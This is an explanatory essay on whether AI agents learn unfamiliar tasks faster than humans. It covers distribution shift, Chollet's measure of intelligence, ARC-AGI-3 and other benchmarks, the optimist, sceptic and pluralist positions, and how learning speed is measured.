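# Whether AI agents learn unfamiliar tasks faster than people, and how generalisation beyond the training data is measured

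## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

An AI agent is a model that acts in an environment over many steps and receives the results of its actions. It may write and run code, play a game or operate a web browser. Most of its ability comes from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to fit a large body of text, images and practice tasks. A model generalises when it also does well on things outside its training data. The claim that agents can learn tasks unlike anything in their training, and do so faster than a person would, assumes an especially demanding kind of generalisation.

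### Three strengths of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that agents can do some unfamiliar tasks. One clear success would establish it, so the debate is mostly about whether the task was really unfamiliar.

A stronger version of the claim is that agents learn such tasks with as little experience as people need. Testing it requires measuring how much experience an agent needed to succeed, in examples studied or moves made, and comparing that amount with a human baseline. A human baseline is the result of a particular group of people under particular conditions.

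The strongest version of the claim is that agents learn faster than people across most of the tasks a person could learn, including languages, trades, sports and office jobs. No test samples fairly from that whole range, so anyone who asserts this version is extrapolating from the tasks researchers happen to have tried.

The last two versions of the claim differ widely. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, of September 2026, reports that OpenAI's model Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games without instructions. This is evidence about the second version, but only for one type of game and one of the two software set-ups tested. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, pointed out that their rules and goals are fixed and closed-ended. It declined to call the model an artificial general intelligence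 (AGI), a term it reserves for a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can.

The underlying idea is much older than today's agents. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) compares two early definitions of AI. In 1968, Marvin Minsky described the field as being about machines performing tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy, in a later paraphrase, described it as being about machines doing tasks they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for. Chollet, then at Google, took up the second definition. He argued that skill by itself is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can reach almost any level of it with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A person who plays chess well must have learned it using abilities that would also have served for other things, whereas a chess program may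 be able to do nothing else. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, given what it knew beforehand and how much experience it had, and expressed this as a formula.

A year later the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, contrasted systems that developers train task by task with systems that handle new tasks by generalising from earlier experience, which spares developers from gathering new data for most new tasks. Ngo's distinction leads to the weakest version of the claim, that the system can generalise to new tasks at all. Chollet's definition leads to the second version because it includes the amount of experience in what it means by intelligence.

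### What makes a task unfamiliar

A model's training distribution is the range of data and tasks its developers trained it on, together with how often each kind occurs. A task is out-of-distribution (OOD) if that distribution would never or very rarely produce it.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a format for grid games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In a hypothetical game of this kind, the keys move a blue square, red cells send it back to the start and a yellow cell ends the level.

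Now suppose a developer has trained a model on recordings of the game. Write *x* for a frame (the picture of the grid at one moment) and *y* for its label, here the best next move. The recordings follow a joint distribution, which splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

The term p(x) is how often each frame occurs, and p(y) is how often each move is the best one. The term p(y|x) is the probability that a move is best given the frame, and p(x|y) is the probability of the frame given the best move. A distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and its test data. The terms form two pairs, p(x) with p(y|x) and p(y) with p(x|y), and in each of the three standard kinds of shift, one term in a pair changes while the other stays the same.

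**Covariate shift** is a change in the input distribution p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. The test levels have longer corridors and more red cells than any in the recordings, but red still sends the player back and yellow still ends the level. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that then has to work at night.

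**Label shift** is a change in how often each label occurs, p(y), while p(x|y), the distribution of inputs for each label, stays the same. Suppose "right" was the best move in 80% of the recorded frames and "left" in the other 20%. A grey cell in the corner appears in 30% of the "right" frames and 60% of the "left" ones. If the grey cell is the only evidence, a model should still favour "right", because 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 is greater than 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If the test levels reverse the overall frequencies, the products become 0.06 for "right" and 0.48 for "left", so "left" is eight times as likely. A model that learned the old frequencies would still choose "right", even though the grey cell is as common within each label as before.

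**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between input and label. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series* (2025) uses a definition in which p(y|x) changes while p(x) stays the same. In the game, the frames would look the same as before, but yellow would now send the player back and red would end the level. A model that sees only the current frame can't detect this change, but an agent can, because it sees the results of its moves. One step onto a yellow cell should be enough to make it reconsider the rules.

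How new that swap is depends on what the developer trained on. If the model trained on ten thousand games in which the colours changed roles every time, a swap is routine, and the model may already have learned to touch each colour once and remember the result. The same swap can therefore be a large shift relative to the distribution of frames in a single game, even when it is no shift relative to the distribution of games. Much of the disagreement over whether agents "really" generalise arises because people have different distributions in mind.

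Authors also disagree on the names. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "concept shift" for the appearance of classes that were absent from training, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls "semantic shift". In the grid game, this would be something like a new key whose use is sometimes the best move.

None of these terms fits an entirely new game very well. Concept shift means that the same frame now requires a different move, so the term applies only if that frame occurs in both sets of data. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the usual definition breaks down when the two distributions cover different inputs. Their replacement uses optimal transport, which matches the points of one distribution to those of another while keeping the total distance between matched points as small as possible. This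 makes it possible to compare inputs that are similar but not identical. They also give an algorithm for estimating the size of the shifts from samples.

Someone with samples of both the training data and the test data can estimate the shift between them, but outsiders don't have the training data for the largest commercial models. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, notes that the edges of training distributions have become harder to identify as companies put billions of dollars' worth of data into them.

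### What changes in the system

"Learning a new task" can refer to quite different processes inside a system. Four terms for these processes recur in the literature, and it helps to compare what has changed in the system after each one.

| Term | What the agent gets for the new game | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot use | The first frame and perhaps an instruction, with no examples | Nothing; the agent works from its existing weights |
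| Few-shot learning | A handful of examples, such as recordings of three levels | The input or the weights, depending on the method |
| In-context learning | Examples, instructions or its own earlier moves, all placed in the input | The input only; the weights stay fixed |
| Fine-tuning | Examples on which the developer continues the training | The weights |

Few-shot learning means learning from a small number of examples, and in-context learning means learning from examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights, though people often treat the terms as synonyms. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the ARC series as a measure of few-shot generalisation on novel tasks. Each of the older ARC puzzles shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some transformation, and the solver must apply the same transformation to a new grid. A language model that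 reads the pairs in its prompt and answers is learning in context. The breakthrough of the 2024 competition was test-time training, which is also few-shot but updates the model's weights on the examples in the task it is solving. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, this method reached 53.5% on the private puzzle set.

In an interactive game, only the agent's first move is strictly zero-shot. Once the agent has pressed a key and seen the result, such as a blue square jumping, that result is part of its input, and it can use it in every later move.

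What a model learns in context is also lost when the input is cleared or runs out of room, whereas a change to the weights stays. Developers get around this with the harness, the software that feeds the model its observations, carries out its actions and controls what it remembers. A harness can let an agent write notes to a file, or it can replace a long history with a summary, a step known as compaction. In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a test in which agents repeatedly play a little-known board game, agents depend on notes to carry specific information past each compaction. An agent that improves at the game has learned in the ordinary sense of the word, although its weights have not changed.

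### How far a system generalises, and new to whom

Chollet arranged generalisation in degrees. The lowest degree covers systems that face no uncertainty, such as a program that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible position.

Local generalisation, or robustness, is the ability to handle new cases from a known distribution after training on a dense sample of it. An image classifier that can tell cats from dogs in new images has it, and so does an agent that completes a new level of a grid game after playing hundreds of others. Chollet held that tests on unseen levels of a familiar game measured only local generalisation.

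Broad generalisation, or flexibility, is the ability to handle a whole category of related tasks, including situations the system's makers could not have foreseen. His examples were a fully self-driving car and a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make a cup of coffee. An agent with flexibility in grid games would handle any rules a designer invented.

Extreme generalisation is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with anything encountered before, across a wide and open-ended range of domains. An agent at this level could go from the grid game to bookkeeping to a card game with unfamiliar rules. Chollet used the term "generality" for extreme generalisation across everything within human experience, which is roughly the range covered by the strongest version of the claim. In 2019, years before any of the agents now in dispute, he thought that arguably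 no AI system had reached even the broad level, and that living things were the only example of the extreme one. His scale doesn't measure learning speed, so a system could be very general and still slow to learn.

Chollet also distinguishes two kinds of generalisation by who has met the task before. System-centric generalisation is success on situations new to the system. Developer-aware generalisation is success on situations new to both the system and its developers. Suppose an engineer who has played all the grid games adds the line "try the rarest colour first" to the agent's instructions. If the agent then succeeds at games it has never seen, its generalisation is system-centric but not developer-aware, because part of the solution came from someone who had seen them. Chollet describes developer-aware generalisation as system-centric generalisation with the developer counted as part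 of the system.

With current models the distinction is hard to apply, because developers can prepare a model for a type of task without having seen the particular tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, a news report of July 2026, notes that Anthropic developed its model Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public, so the company could have trained it on similar puzzles. The Decoder offers this as a plausible explanation for part of the model's gain but has no evidence that it happened. Even so, the possibility puts the hidden games somewhere between familiar and unfamiliar, because the developers already knew the format even if the rules are new to everyone.

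### First contact and practice

"Learn" can also mean either working out a new task on first contact or getting better at it through repeated practice, and a tester has to measure these two abilities separately.

Chollet's definition, as researchers usually apply it, is about the first. *PotARCin* (2026), which examines whether models that solve an ARC puzzle can reuse the rule they found, states that "skill acquisition" in this sense means inferring a rule within one task from its few demonstrations, not extended training or continual learning. ARC-AGI-3 likewise scores the number of moves an agent needs in a game it has not seen before. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, since each game has at least six levels and the later ones build on the earlier ones, so a player gets a little practice. Still, the designers aimed for games that a person can finish in about twenty minutes.

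Practice is a matter of hours or months. On the board game test, one playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours, and an agent normally gets ten, with only the last two counting. To isolate what practice adds, Epoch AI subtracts one score from another:

learning score = best of the final two playthroughs out of ten − best of two playthroughs with no chance to practise

An agent can do well on first contact with a task and still have a learning score of zero, if it was good from the start and didn't improve. On a graph of score against attempts, first contact determines how high the line begins and practice determines how steeply it climbs. An agent could therefore be far ahead of a person after an hour and behind after fifty, so whether it is "faster than people" would depend on when the two were compared. Most jobs are closer to the fifty-hour case. Epoch AI also raises the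 safety concern that tests before release are less likely to catch dangerous capabilities if a model can acquire them through practice afterwards.

In July 2026 Epoch AI found that newer models scored higher on the board game than older ones, but the whole improvement came from higher starting scores, and the models showed no sign of learning from one playthrough to the next. By October, however, Epoch AI had reported that Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more of the game's 21 objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, in one experimental setting, and that other leading models gained between two and three.

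## Three answers and the case for each

Researchers give three answers to whether AI agents learn unfamiliar tasks as fast as people. Optimists think agents already do, or soon will. Sceptics think people are still better learners, because models do well only on tasks their training covered. Pluralists think there is no single answer, because the ranking depends on which resource a tester counts and which kind of task they pick. These labels are loose, because several researchers have changed their position since 2025 and some have made arguments that support more than one side.

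### The optimists: agents learn as fast as people, or soon will

The optimists' argument has four premises:

1. Training on a very wide range of tasks teaches a model how to learn, as well as how to do those particular tasks.
2. Most tasks that look new are new combinations of familiar parts.
3. A model that knows how to learn and recognises the parts needs only a little experience to work out how they fit together.
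4. The training of the best models is now broad enough, or soon will be, to supply the parts of most tasks that people learn.

Therefore, agents can learn most unfamiliar tasks with as little experience as people need, or will soon be able to.

Ngo made an early version of this argument in 2020, starting from how people acquired their abilities. Evolution and childhood trained people in perception, movement, language, social life and rapid learning. Almost none of that training was on the tasks adults now do for a living, yet a person can become a good chief executive with little further training by reusing skills learned elsewhere. Ngo attributed much of this ability to abstraction, which lets people pick out what different situations have in common instead of learning each one afresh.

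Ngo thought AI could take the same route. A developer can't easily train a model directly to run a company, because each decision depends on the industry, the staff, the competitors and the government in power, and there are too few chief executives to supply the data. But a developer could train an agent to follow instructions in a simulated world, and the planning and learning skills it acquired there might carry over to real jobs. Ngo also considered whether general intelligence depends on something peculiar to human history, such as a social arms race among our ancestors. He replied that developers could recreate most such conditions in artificial training environments. He argued that fast learners are possible, but left open when they would arrive.

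The evidence in 2020 came mainly from language models. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text, and it then did well on many other language tasks without task-specific training. Its successor GPT-3, which Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2020, could pick up a task from a few demonstrations in its prompt. By August 2026, optimists could treat this kind of transfer as settled. *Visual General Intelligence* (2026), a white paper from Google DeepMind, starts from the GPT series' success on unseen tasks and discusses what training on images and video might produce.

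### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) tests premises 1 and 3 more directly. The team trained an agent, AdA, solely to learn new tasks quickly.

AdA played in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task has a goal, a landscape, objects and a set of rules for what happens when objects meet. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might vanish and a purple cube appear. The designers could hide a whole rule, or only one of its objects or the condition that triggers it. The agent then had to experiment, and some experiments used up objects it needed.

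Each trial, or attempt at a task, lasted 10 to 40 seconds. The world then reset, but the agent kept its memory. During training, the agent got one to six trials at a task before the team cleared its memory and gave it another task. An agent that remembers which objects combined usefully in the first trial can collect more reward in the second, so the training favoured agents that explored early and used what they found. Ordinary reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts a model's weights by trial and error so that it earns more reward. In meta-reinforcement learning, the method used here, the weights come to contain a procedure for learning, which then runs in the agent's memory. The team did not change the weights during testing, so AdA learned about new tasks only in context.

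Most of the randomly generated tasks were too easy or too hard to teach AdA anything, so the team used two methods to select tasks at the edge of its ability. In one, they compared AdA's score on each candidate task with that of a player that did nothing, and trained AdA on the task only if the two scores met certain conditions. In the other, they kept an archive of tasks with high estimated regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best achievable score.

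The researchers wrote the test tasks by hand and kept them out of training. They report that AdA adapted to these tasks as effectively and efficiently as people, and that in a human study it adapted on a timescale close to that of trained players. In one example, the agent found a valid solution after less than a minute of experience and a better one later. The team also found that adaptation depended on the size and complexity of the range of training tasks, as premise 1 implies. Adaptation also depended on memory. Agents that could look back at stored moments adapted, but an agent with a plain recurrent network, an older design that squeezes the past into one running state, did not.

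AdA is good evidence that broad training can produce an agent that learns new tasks quickly, provided they resemble its training tasks. The hand-written test tasks were new, but they used the same kinds of object and the same rule language as the training tasks. The comparison with people also counted only learning during the test, which left out AdA's earlier training. The first phase of that training took four billion steps, or about 17 years of continuous play if each step was one observation.

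### From XLand to Astra

Astra strengthens the optimists' case because it is a general model, which OpenAI sells for office work, programming and research. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI says the model has saturated ARC-AGI-3, meaning that almost no room for improvement remains. The announcement quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who called Astra a step change both in solving novel environments and in learning to do so efficiently. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further, saying he personally believes the company has reached AGI, though he left it to users to decide whether this model meets the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

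Much of OpenAI's announcement concerns how quickly Astra completes tasks, such as filling in forms or testing software, which is separate from how quickly it learns them. A pocket calculator, for example, multiplies faster than any person without having learned to. Kamradt's remark about learning efficiency therefore supports the optimists' argument more than the demonstrations of speed do.

Critics first objected to the software behind the headline score. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% with a more basic one. Astra scored 62.7% with the basic harness.

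Chollet had made a more general version of this objection in March. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, he argued that a true AGI shouldn't need task-specific human guidance when ordinary people manage the same task without any. In testing with Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had used a hand-crafted harness and scored 97.1% on a known game but 0% on an unfamiliar one, so most of its skill at the known game came from what people had built for that game.

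OpenAI replies in a footnote to its announcement that its harness changes two settings to match real-world use, and that neither change specifically targets ARC-AGI-3. This seems right, though incomplete. Software that manages memory in the same way for every game doesn't contain the solution to any of them, and human players can also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. Even without the two changes, the gain from 7.8% to 62.7% is very large.

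Premise 4 is harder to defend. Success at grid games shows that Astra's training supplied the parts of grid games, but not that it supplied the parts of plumbing or hospital management, where rules are unclear and feedback may take months. Optimists can reply that the range of tasks agents can handle keeps widening. Google DeepMind (2026), for instance, claims human-like play for SIMA 2, an agent that uses an ordinary keyboard and mouse in commercial 3D video games. But this supports "soon will" rather than "already do", and it assumes the trend will extend to areas where nobody has measured it.

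### The sceptics: people are still the better learners

The sceptics' argument also has four premises:

1. A model does well on tasks that its training covered closely, and much worse on tasks beyond them.
2. Companies train their models on the kinds of task that appear in tests, so a high score partly reflects coverage rather than an ability to learn.
3. People can learn tasks that they have never practised, often within hours.
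4. Work and daily life keep producing tasks that no training has covered.

Therefore, people remain the better learners of unfamiliar tasks, even when a model beats them on a test.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who later founded Safe Superintelligence, is the best-known defender of the first two premises. In the November 2025 episode *Ilya Sutskever* of the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". One of his examples, which the technology news site CTech recounts, is a coding assistant that does well on difficult programming tests but fixes one bug by introducing another. When the user complains, it apologises and brings back the first bug, and this can go on indefinitely.

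Sutskever offered two explanations. RL may make models too narrowly focused, and the people who design RL training may take inspiration from the tests they want their models to do well on. He compared such a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent at it, but not correspondingly good at other things.

He also proposed that people have a value function, an estimate of how well things are going partway through a task, and that models lack one. TeamDay's *Ilya Sutskever on Why Models Still Can't Generalize Like Humans* summarises his contrast between a teenager, who can learn to drive in about ten hours, and a model in RL training, which gets no learning signal until it has finished a task and received a score. A driver who drifts out of lane knows at once that something is wrong. Sutskever suggested that evolution may have built this value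 function into people in the form of emotions, and he cited a stroke patient who lost emotional processing and became unable to make decisions. One patient is weak evidence for a theory of learning, but if the theory is right, developers would need to add a similar value function to models.

If Sutskever is right, larger models of the same kind won't close the gap. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) records his view that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming what models can do, and that progress would again depend on research. Astra doesn't settle whether he was right. OpenAI credits it to years of research as well as large bets on pre-training and RL, so an outsider can't tell how much of the improvement came from scale.

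Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues reached a similar conclusion from games. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises their 2026 paper, which finds a different obstacle in each of the main approaches. RL agents tend to learn the exact scenarios they trained on, so a change of colours can ruin their play. Programs that plan ahead, as in chess, need a fast and accurate simulation of the game, which most modern video games don't provide. Language models trained mostly on text and saw few records of moves and their results, and they have no good way to build up knowledge over a long period of play.

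Language models are excellent programmers, which looks like a counterexample to premise 1, but Togelius and his colleagues explain it in a way that makes the premise more persuasive. They argue that programming is like a game, with clear rules and goals and immediate feedback from tests, and that companies have trained models on it extensively. OpenAI attributes part of Astra's strength in professional work to targeted training for professional environments, which fits this pattern.

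In July 2026, Epoch AI drew a more cautious version of the conclusion from its board game. Agents played poorly and barely improved. Epoch AI thought that focused training on such games would plausibly help, and that companies probably hadn't made it a priority. It inferred that AI systems "remain fairly limited by their training distributions". The inference is reasonable, but it relies on guesses about what companies prioritised and what different training would have achieved. Epoch AI also warned that a simple change to the set-up might have improved play. The July result no longer describes the best models, because Epoch AI had reported gains by October.

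### How Chollet's view changed

Chollet has influenced the sceptics more than anyone, and he has also changed his position the most. Premise 2 comes from his 2019 argument that training can produce skill without intelligence. The ARC tests were his attempt to measure the ability that remains without the advantage of training.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. In February, Chollet had expected models to master the games in about a year, and had warned that scores would climb fast if the large companies targeted the test directly. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that, around the launch, he said any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI.

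The improvement took less than six months. After Astra's result in September, Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had foreseen and brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). His reaction carries more weight than an optimist's would, because he designed the test to expose the weakness he expected to find and had said beforehand how he would interpret a success.

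His organisation had made a more specific prediction that proved wrong. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected the number of moves to still distinguish AI from people. A model might finish a game, but only after much more exploration than a person needs. That is still true of programs that try everything, but the best models either failed to understand a game or, once they understood its mechanics, generally played about as efficiently as people do. Sceptics can therefore no longer claim that models learn new games only inefficiently, at least for games of this kind.

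Chollet changed his view of how soon AGI will come, but ARC Prize kept its definition of the term. Mike Knoop, ARC Prize's other co-founder, wrote after the Astra result that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", TNW reports. Someone can accept every number in that result and still doubt that it extends to the wider range of human skills.

### Whether scepticism can survive Astra

Astra's performance is the hardest evidence for sceptics to explain. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes Togelius and his colleagues as writing that a language model facing a game it hasn't seen will meet with "almost certain failure". This is no longer literally true. The hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 were new to Astra, and it completed nearly all of them when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

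Sceptics reply that the games are small and tidy compared with the games people buy, let alone with a job. They also raise the same doubt as they did about Claude Opus 5, that a developer who knows the format can train a model on similar games. Both replies are plausible, but the second could undermine the sceptics' own position. If they take any success as proof that training covered the task, and any failure as proof that it didn't, no result could count against premise 1.

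The solution is to name a test in advance. Chollet did so and then revised his forecast. The test named by Togelius and his colleagues requires a model to play and win any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store, without earlier training on them, in about the time a person would need. They said researchers were "nowhere near solving" this challenge. If a model passed, a sceptic who still appealed to hidden coverage would have to show where that coverage came from.

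Optimists also dispute premise 3. A teenager who learns to drive in ten hours has already spent some sixteen years seeing, moving and judging distances, with a brain shaped by a much longer period of evolution. The ten-hour figure excludes all of this, just as AdA's few minutes exclude its billions of training steps. Sceptics can answer that evolution has had little time to select for skills such as mathematical reasoning, a point Ngo made for a different purpose. People learn algebra anyway, so an inherited head start can't be the whole explanation for how well they learn. This answer works less well for driving, which depends heavily on good vision and fast reactions.

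### The pluralists: no single verdict is possible

Pluralism has fewer declared supporters, and its premises come from people who were mostly arguing about something else. Put together, they make this argument:

1. "Faster" means using less of some resource, such as moves, examples, hours, money or earlier experience.
2. Whether agents or people come out ahead depends on which resource a tester counts.
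3. Even for a single resource, the ranking changes from one kind of task to another.
4. No single way of weighting the resources and the tasks is the correct one.

Therefore, "agents learn faster than people" is neither true nor false until someone names the resource and the tasks.

Astra's own results support premise 2, since it used fewer moves than people but cost more per game. At its strongest setting, it used about half as many moves per level as the human baseline. Running it on the hidden games at that setting cost $17,332, which is more than $128 a game because the hidden set is only part of the benchmark's 135 games. ARC Prize paid its human participants about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

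The best evidence for premise 3 is the contrast between short games and long ones. Epoch AI guessed in July that the leading agents would beat many inexperienced people on a first playthrough of its board game, although an expert scored far higher than any agent. Driving, cooking and nursing would add more rankings because they also require a body.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh has been the most explicit about premise 4. In *OpenAI says the AGI era is here. Experts disagree*, published by Information Age in September 2026, he says that ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system adapts and its fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about new problems without relying on stored knowledge. He thinks the test leaves out many other aspects of general intelligence, and that the word "general" probably means that "there will never be a single test".

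The weighting problem already affects comparisons between models. Pixel Magazine describes two indices, one from Epoch AI and one from Artificial Analysis, that each combine results from many tests into one number. When Astra came out, it was clearly first on Epoch AI's index, but on Artificial Analysis's it tied with its predecessor and was behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The two organisations had chosen different tests and combined them differently. These indices measure ability rather than speed of learning, but a combined measure of learning speed would have the same problem.

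A small calculation shows how much the weights can matter. For each kind of task *t*, let F(t) be the share of tasks on which an agent needs less of the chosen resource than a person, and let w(t) be the weight given to that kind of task, with all the weights adding up to 1. The overall share is then

V = Σ w(t) · F(t)

Suppose an agent is ahead of people on 96% of short grid games and on 10% of long board games. The second figure is invented. If the two kinds of game count equally, V is 0.53 and the agent is slightly ahead. If long games count for nine tenths of the total, V for the same agent falls to about 0.19 and people are far ahead.

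Under the same formula, pluralism would fail if agents one day needed less of every resource than people on almost every task of every kind. V would then be close to 1 whatever the weights, and the optimists would be right. Premises 2 and 3 describe the present mixture of results, and better agents could make them false, so pluralists can't treat their conclusion as a permanent truth about the word "faster".

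Lance Ying, Ryan Truong and colleagues (2026) raise a different challenge. They think a tester can fix the resource and the tasks in a sensible way. In *AI GameStore*, they propose drawing representative samples from all the games that people have designed or will design for one another. The tester would give the machine the same amount of play as a typical human player and compare how well each had learned. They acknowledge that their own study is only a very small first step, but carrying out the full plan would give one verdict about a very wide range of tasks.

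Pluralists can reply that the verdict depends partly on the range of tasks chosen. *AI GameStore* defines human games as games that at least some people can learn and enjoy. It rejects the older idea of sampling from all possible tasks, because most of those would be games that nobody would build or want to play. This is a good reason if the aim is to test whether machines can do what people do. But the definition also means that every game in the sample suits human abilities, as Togelius and his colleagues say of well-designed games in general. Machines might do better against people on a sample of all possible tasks, where human intuition would help less.

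The reply is a successful argument against a general verdict on learning, but a much weaker one against verdicts about particular tasks, which are what most people want. An employer who wonders whether an agent could learn a bookkeeping job already has a task in mind, and can decide whether money or time matters more. The pluralists' conclusion gives that employer a reason to ask a narrower question, which may well have an answer.

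### Where the three sides part

- **Starting the clock:** Optimists usually start counting when the agent first meets the task, while sceptics want to take account of its training, and neither side has an agreed way to count a person's childhood and evolution.
- **Choice of resource:** An agent that needs fewer moves than a person may need more money, and only pluralists treat this as a reason to withhold an overall verdict.
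- **Unfamiliarity:** Sceptics doubt that a hidden game is really new if developers knew the format and could train on games like it, whereas optimists think new rules are enough.
- **Learning from a prompt:** Optimists think that a model can build a new skill from a few examples, and sceptics suspect that it often finds one that training had already stored.
- **The software around the model:** People disagree about whether a harness that preserves an agent's memory is part of the learner or outside help.
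- **Practice:** Optimists expect agents to keep improving over many attempts as people do, and sceptics think that this is where agents are weakest.
- **Reach:** Optimists take fast learning in games with fixed rules as a sign of what agents will do in open-ended work, and sceptics think that such work needs abilities the games don't test.
- **A fair sample:** Pluralists deny that any one selection of tasks could stand for everything people learn, while the plan in *AI GameStore* assumes that human games come close enough to be useful.

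## What "faster" means: actions, examples, time, cost and earlier experience

A learning curve shows how well a learner performs after using a certain amount of some resource, such as attempts, moves or hours. To compare the speed of two learners, a tester fixes a level of performance and asks how much of the resource each one needs to reach it. If s(n) is a learner's score after n attempts, the number of attempts it needs to reach level L is

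N(L) = the smallest n for which s(n) ≥ L

and the faster learner is the one with the smaller N(L).

### Curves that cross

The choice of L can decide who counts as faster. Suppose an agent starts well at a new board game but soon levels off, with s(n) = 70 − 30/n, while a person starts badly but keeps improving, with s(n) = 100 − 800/(n + 9). On the first attempt the agent scores 40 and the person 20. These numbers are invented, but learning curves with these shapes are fairly common.

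| Target score | Attempts the agent needs | Attempts the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 5 |
| 60 | 3 | 11 |
| 69 | 30 | 17 |
| 80 | never gets there | 31 |

The agent reaches a score of 60 almost four times as fast, but it is slower to reach 69 and cannot reach 80 with any amount of practice. If a job requires a score of 60, the agent is the faster learner for it. But someone who chooses the target score after seeing the learning curves can make either learner look faster. Chollet therefore argued that a comparison needs a fixed skill threshold that both learners can reach.

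*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) gives a case in which one program's lead over another depends on the number of moves allowed. It compares three programs on ARC-AGI-3, a set of grid games without instructions. The first, Graph, explores on its own. The second adds WARC, a neural network that ranks the moves Graph might make. The third, WARC-Agent, also retrains that network after every move. Within 380 moves, the three cleared a game's first level in 13%, 19% and 40% of runs. Within 1,000 moves, the figures were 32%, 34% and 46%, so WARC-Agent's lead over Graph shrank from 27 percentage points to 14.

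### Actions in the environment

*ARC-AGI-3* scores agents on the number of actions they take, as a proxy for data, time, computation and risk, and calls this choice an "opinionated decision". An action is a turn that affects the game, so reasoning steps and tool calls inside the model don't count.

A learner scores well on this measure if it forms a theory early and tests it with a few well-chosen moves, and badly if it tries everything. The measure makes most sense where each action is expensive or dangerous. A chemist with three samples left cares far more about how many experiments a colleague needs than about how long the colleague thinks between them.

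However, counting interactions leaves out the thinking done between them. An agent that works through a thousand possible continuations before each key press gets the same score as one that saw the answer at once. In *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026), agents competed in a series of games under the same limits on interaction, but their total use of tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes) varied more than fivefold. Qwen 3.8 used 1,454 million and won three gold medals, while GPT6-sol used 260 million and won four. More thinking doesn't always help, then, but a count of interactions can't show which agents relied on it.

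People can also think without adding to their action count, but the human players in ARC-AGI-3's tests had less reason to. They had 90 minutes for a session and received $5 for each game they solved, which encouraged them to solve more games. That sometimes means pressing a key to see what happens instead of working it out.

An action count also mixes learning a rule with carrying out a plan. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3's public games, and compared their play with published records of language model agents. On average, people recognised a rule 90.8 actions after it first took effect, against 24.4 for agents with harnesses. Once they had recognised all the main rules of a level, people took another 95.1 actions to finish it, and agents took another 49.2. The researchers also found 136 slips,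 such as clicking just outside a button, in 144 successful human playthroughs, and seven in 119 successful agent playthroughs.

These figures suggest that agents need fewer moves than people, both to learn a task and to carry it out. The comparison is rough because the researchers had told the players that a detailed commentary mattered more than finishing quickly, and because agents write down their conclusions, which makes it easier to tell when they have worked something out.

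An agent may also waste moves because it misreads the picture rather than because it is slow to learn the rule. When *DiG-bench* (2026) converted five of the public games into text, people no longer had the advantage in steps that they had over AI on the original games. The conversion changed some of the puzzles, so this evidence is only suggestive.

### Examples

Sample efficiency is how few examples or interactions a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. In the older ARC puzzles the examples are pairs of grids, and Chollet's original set had an average of 3.3 pairs per puzzle. A learner that can find a rule in very little data does well on this measure, but counting examples doesn't measure how much information each one contains or how often the learner goes over it.

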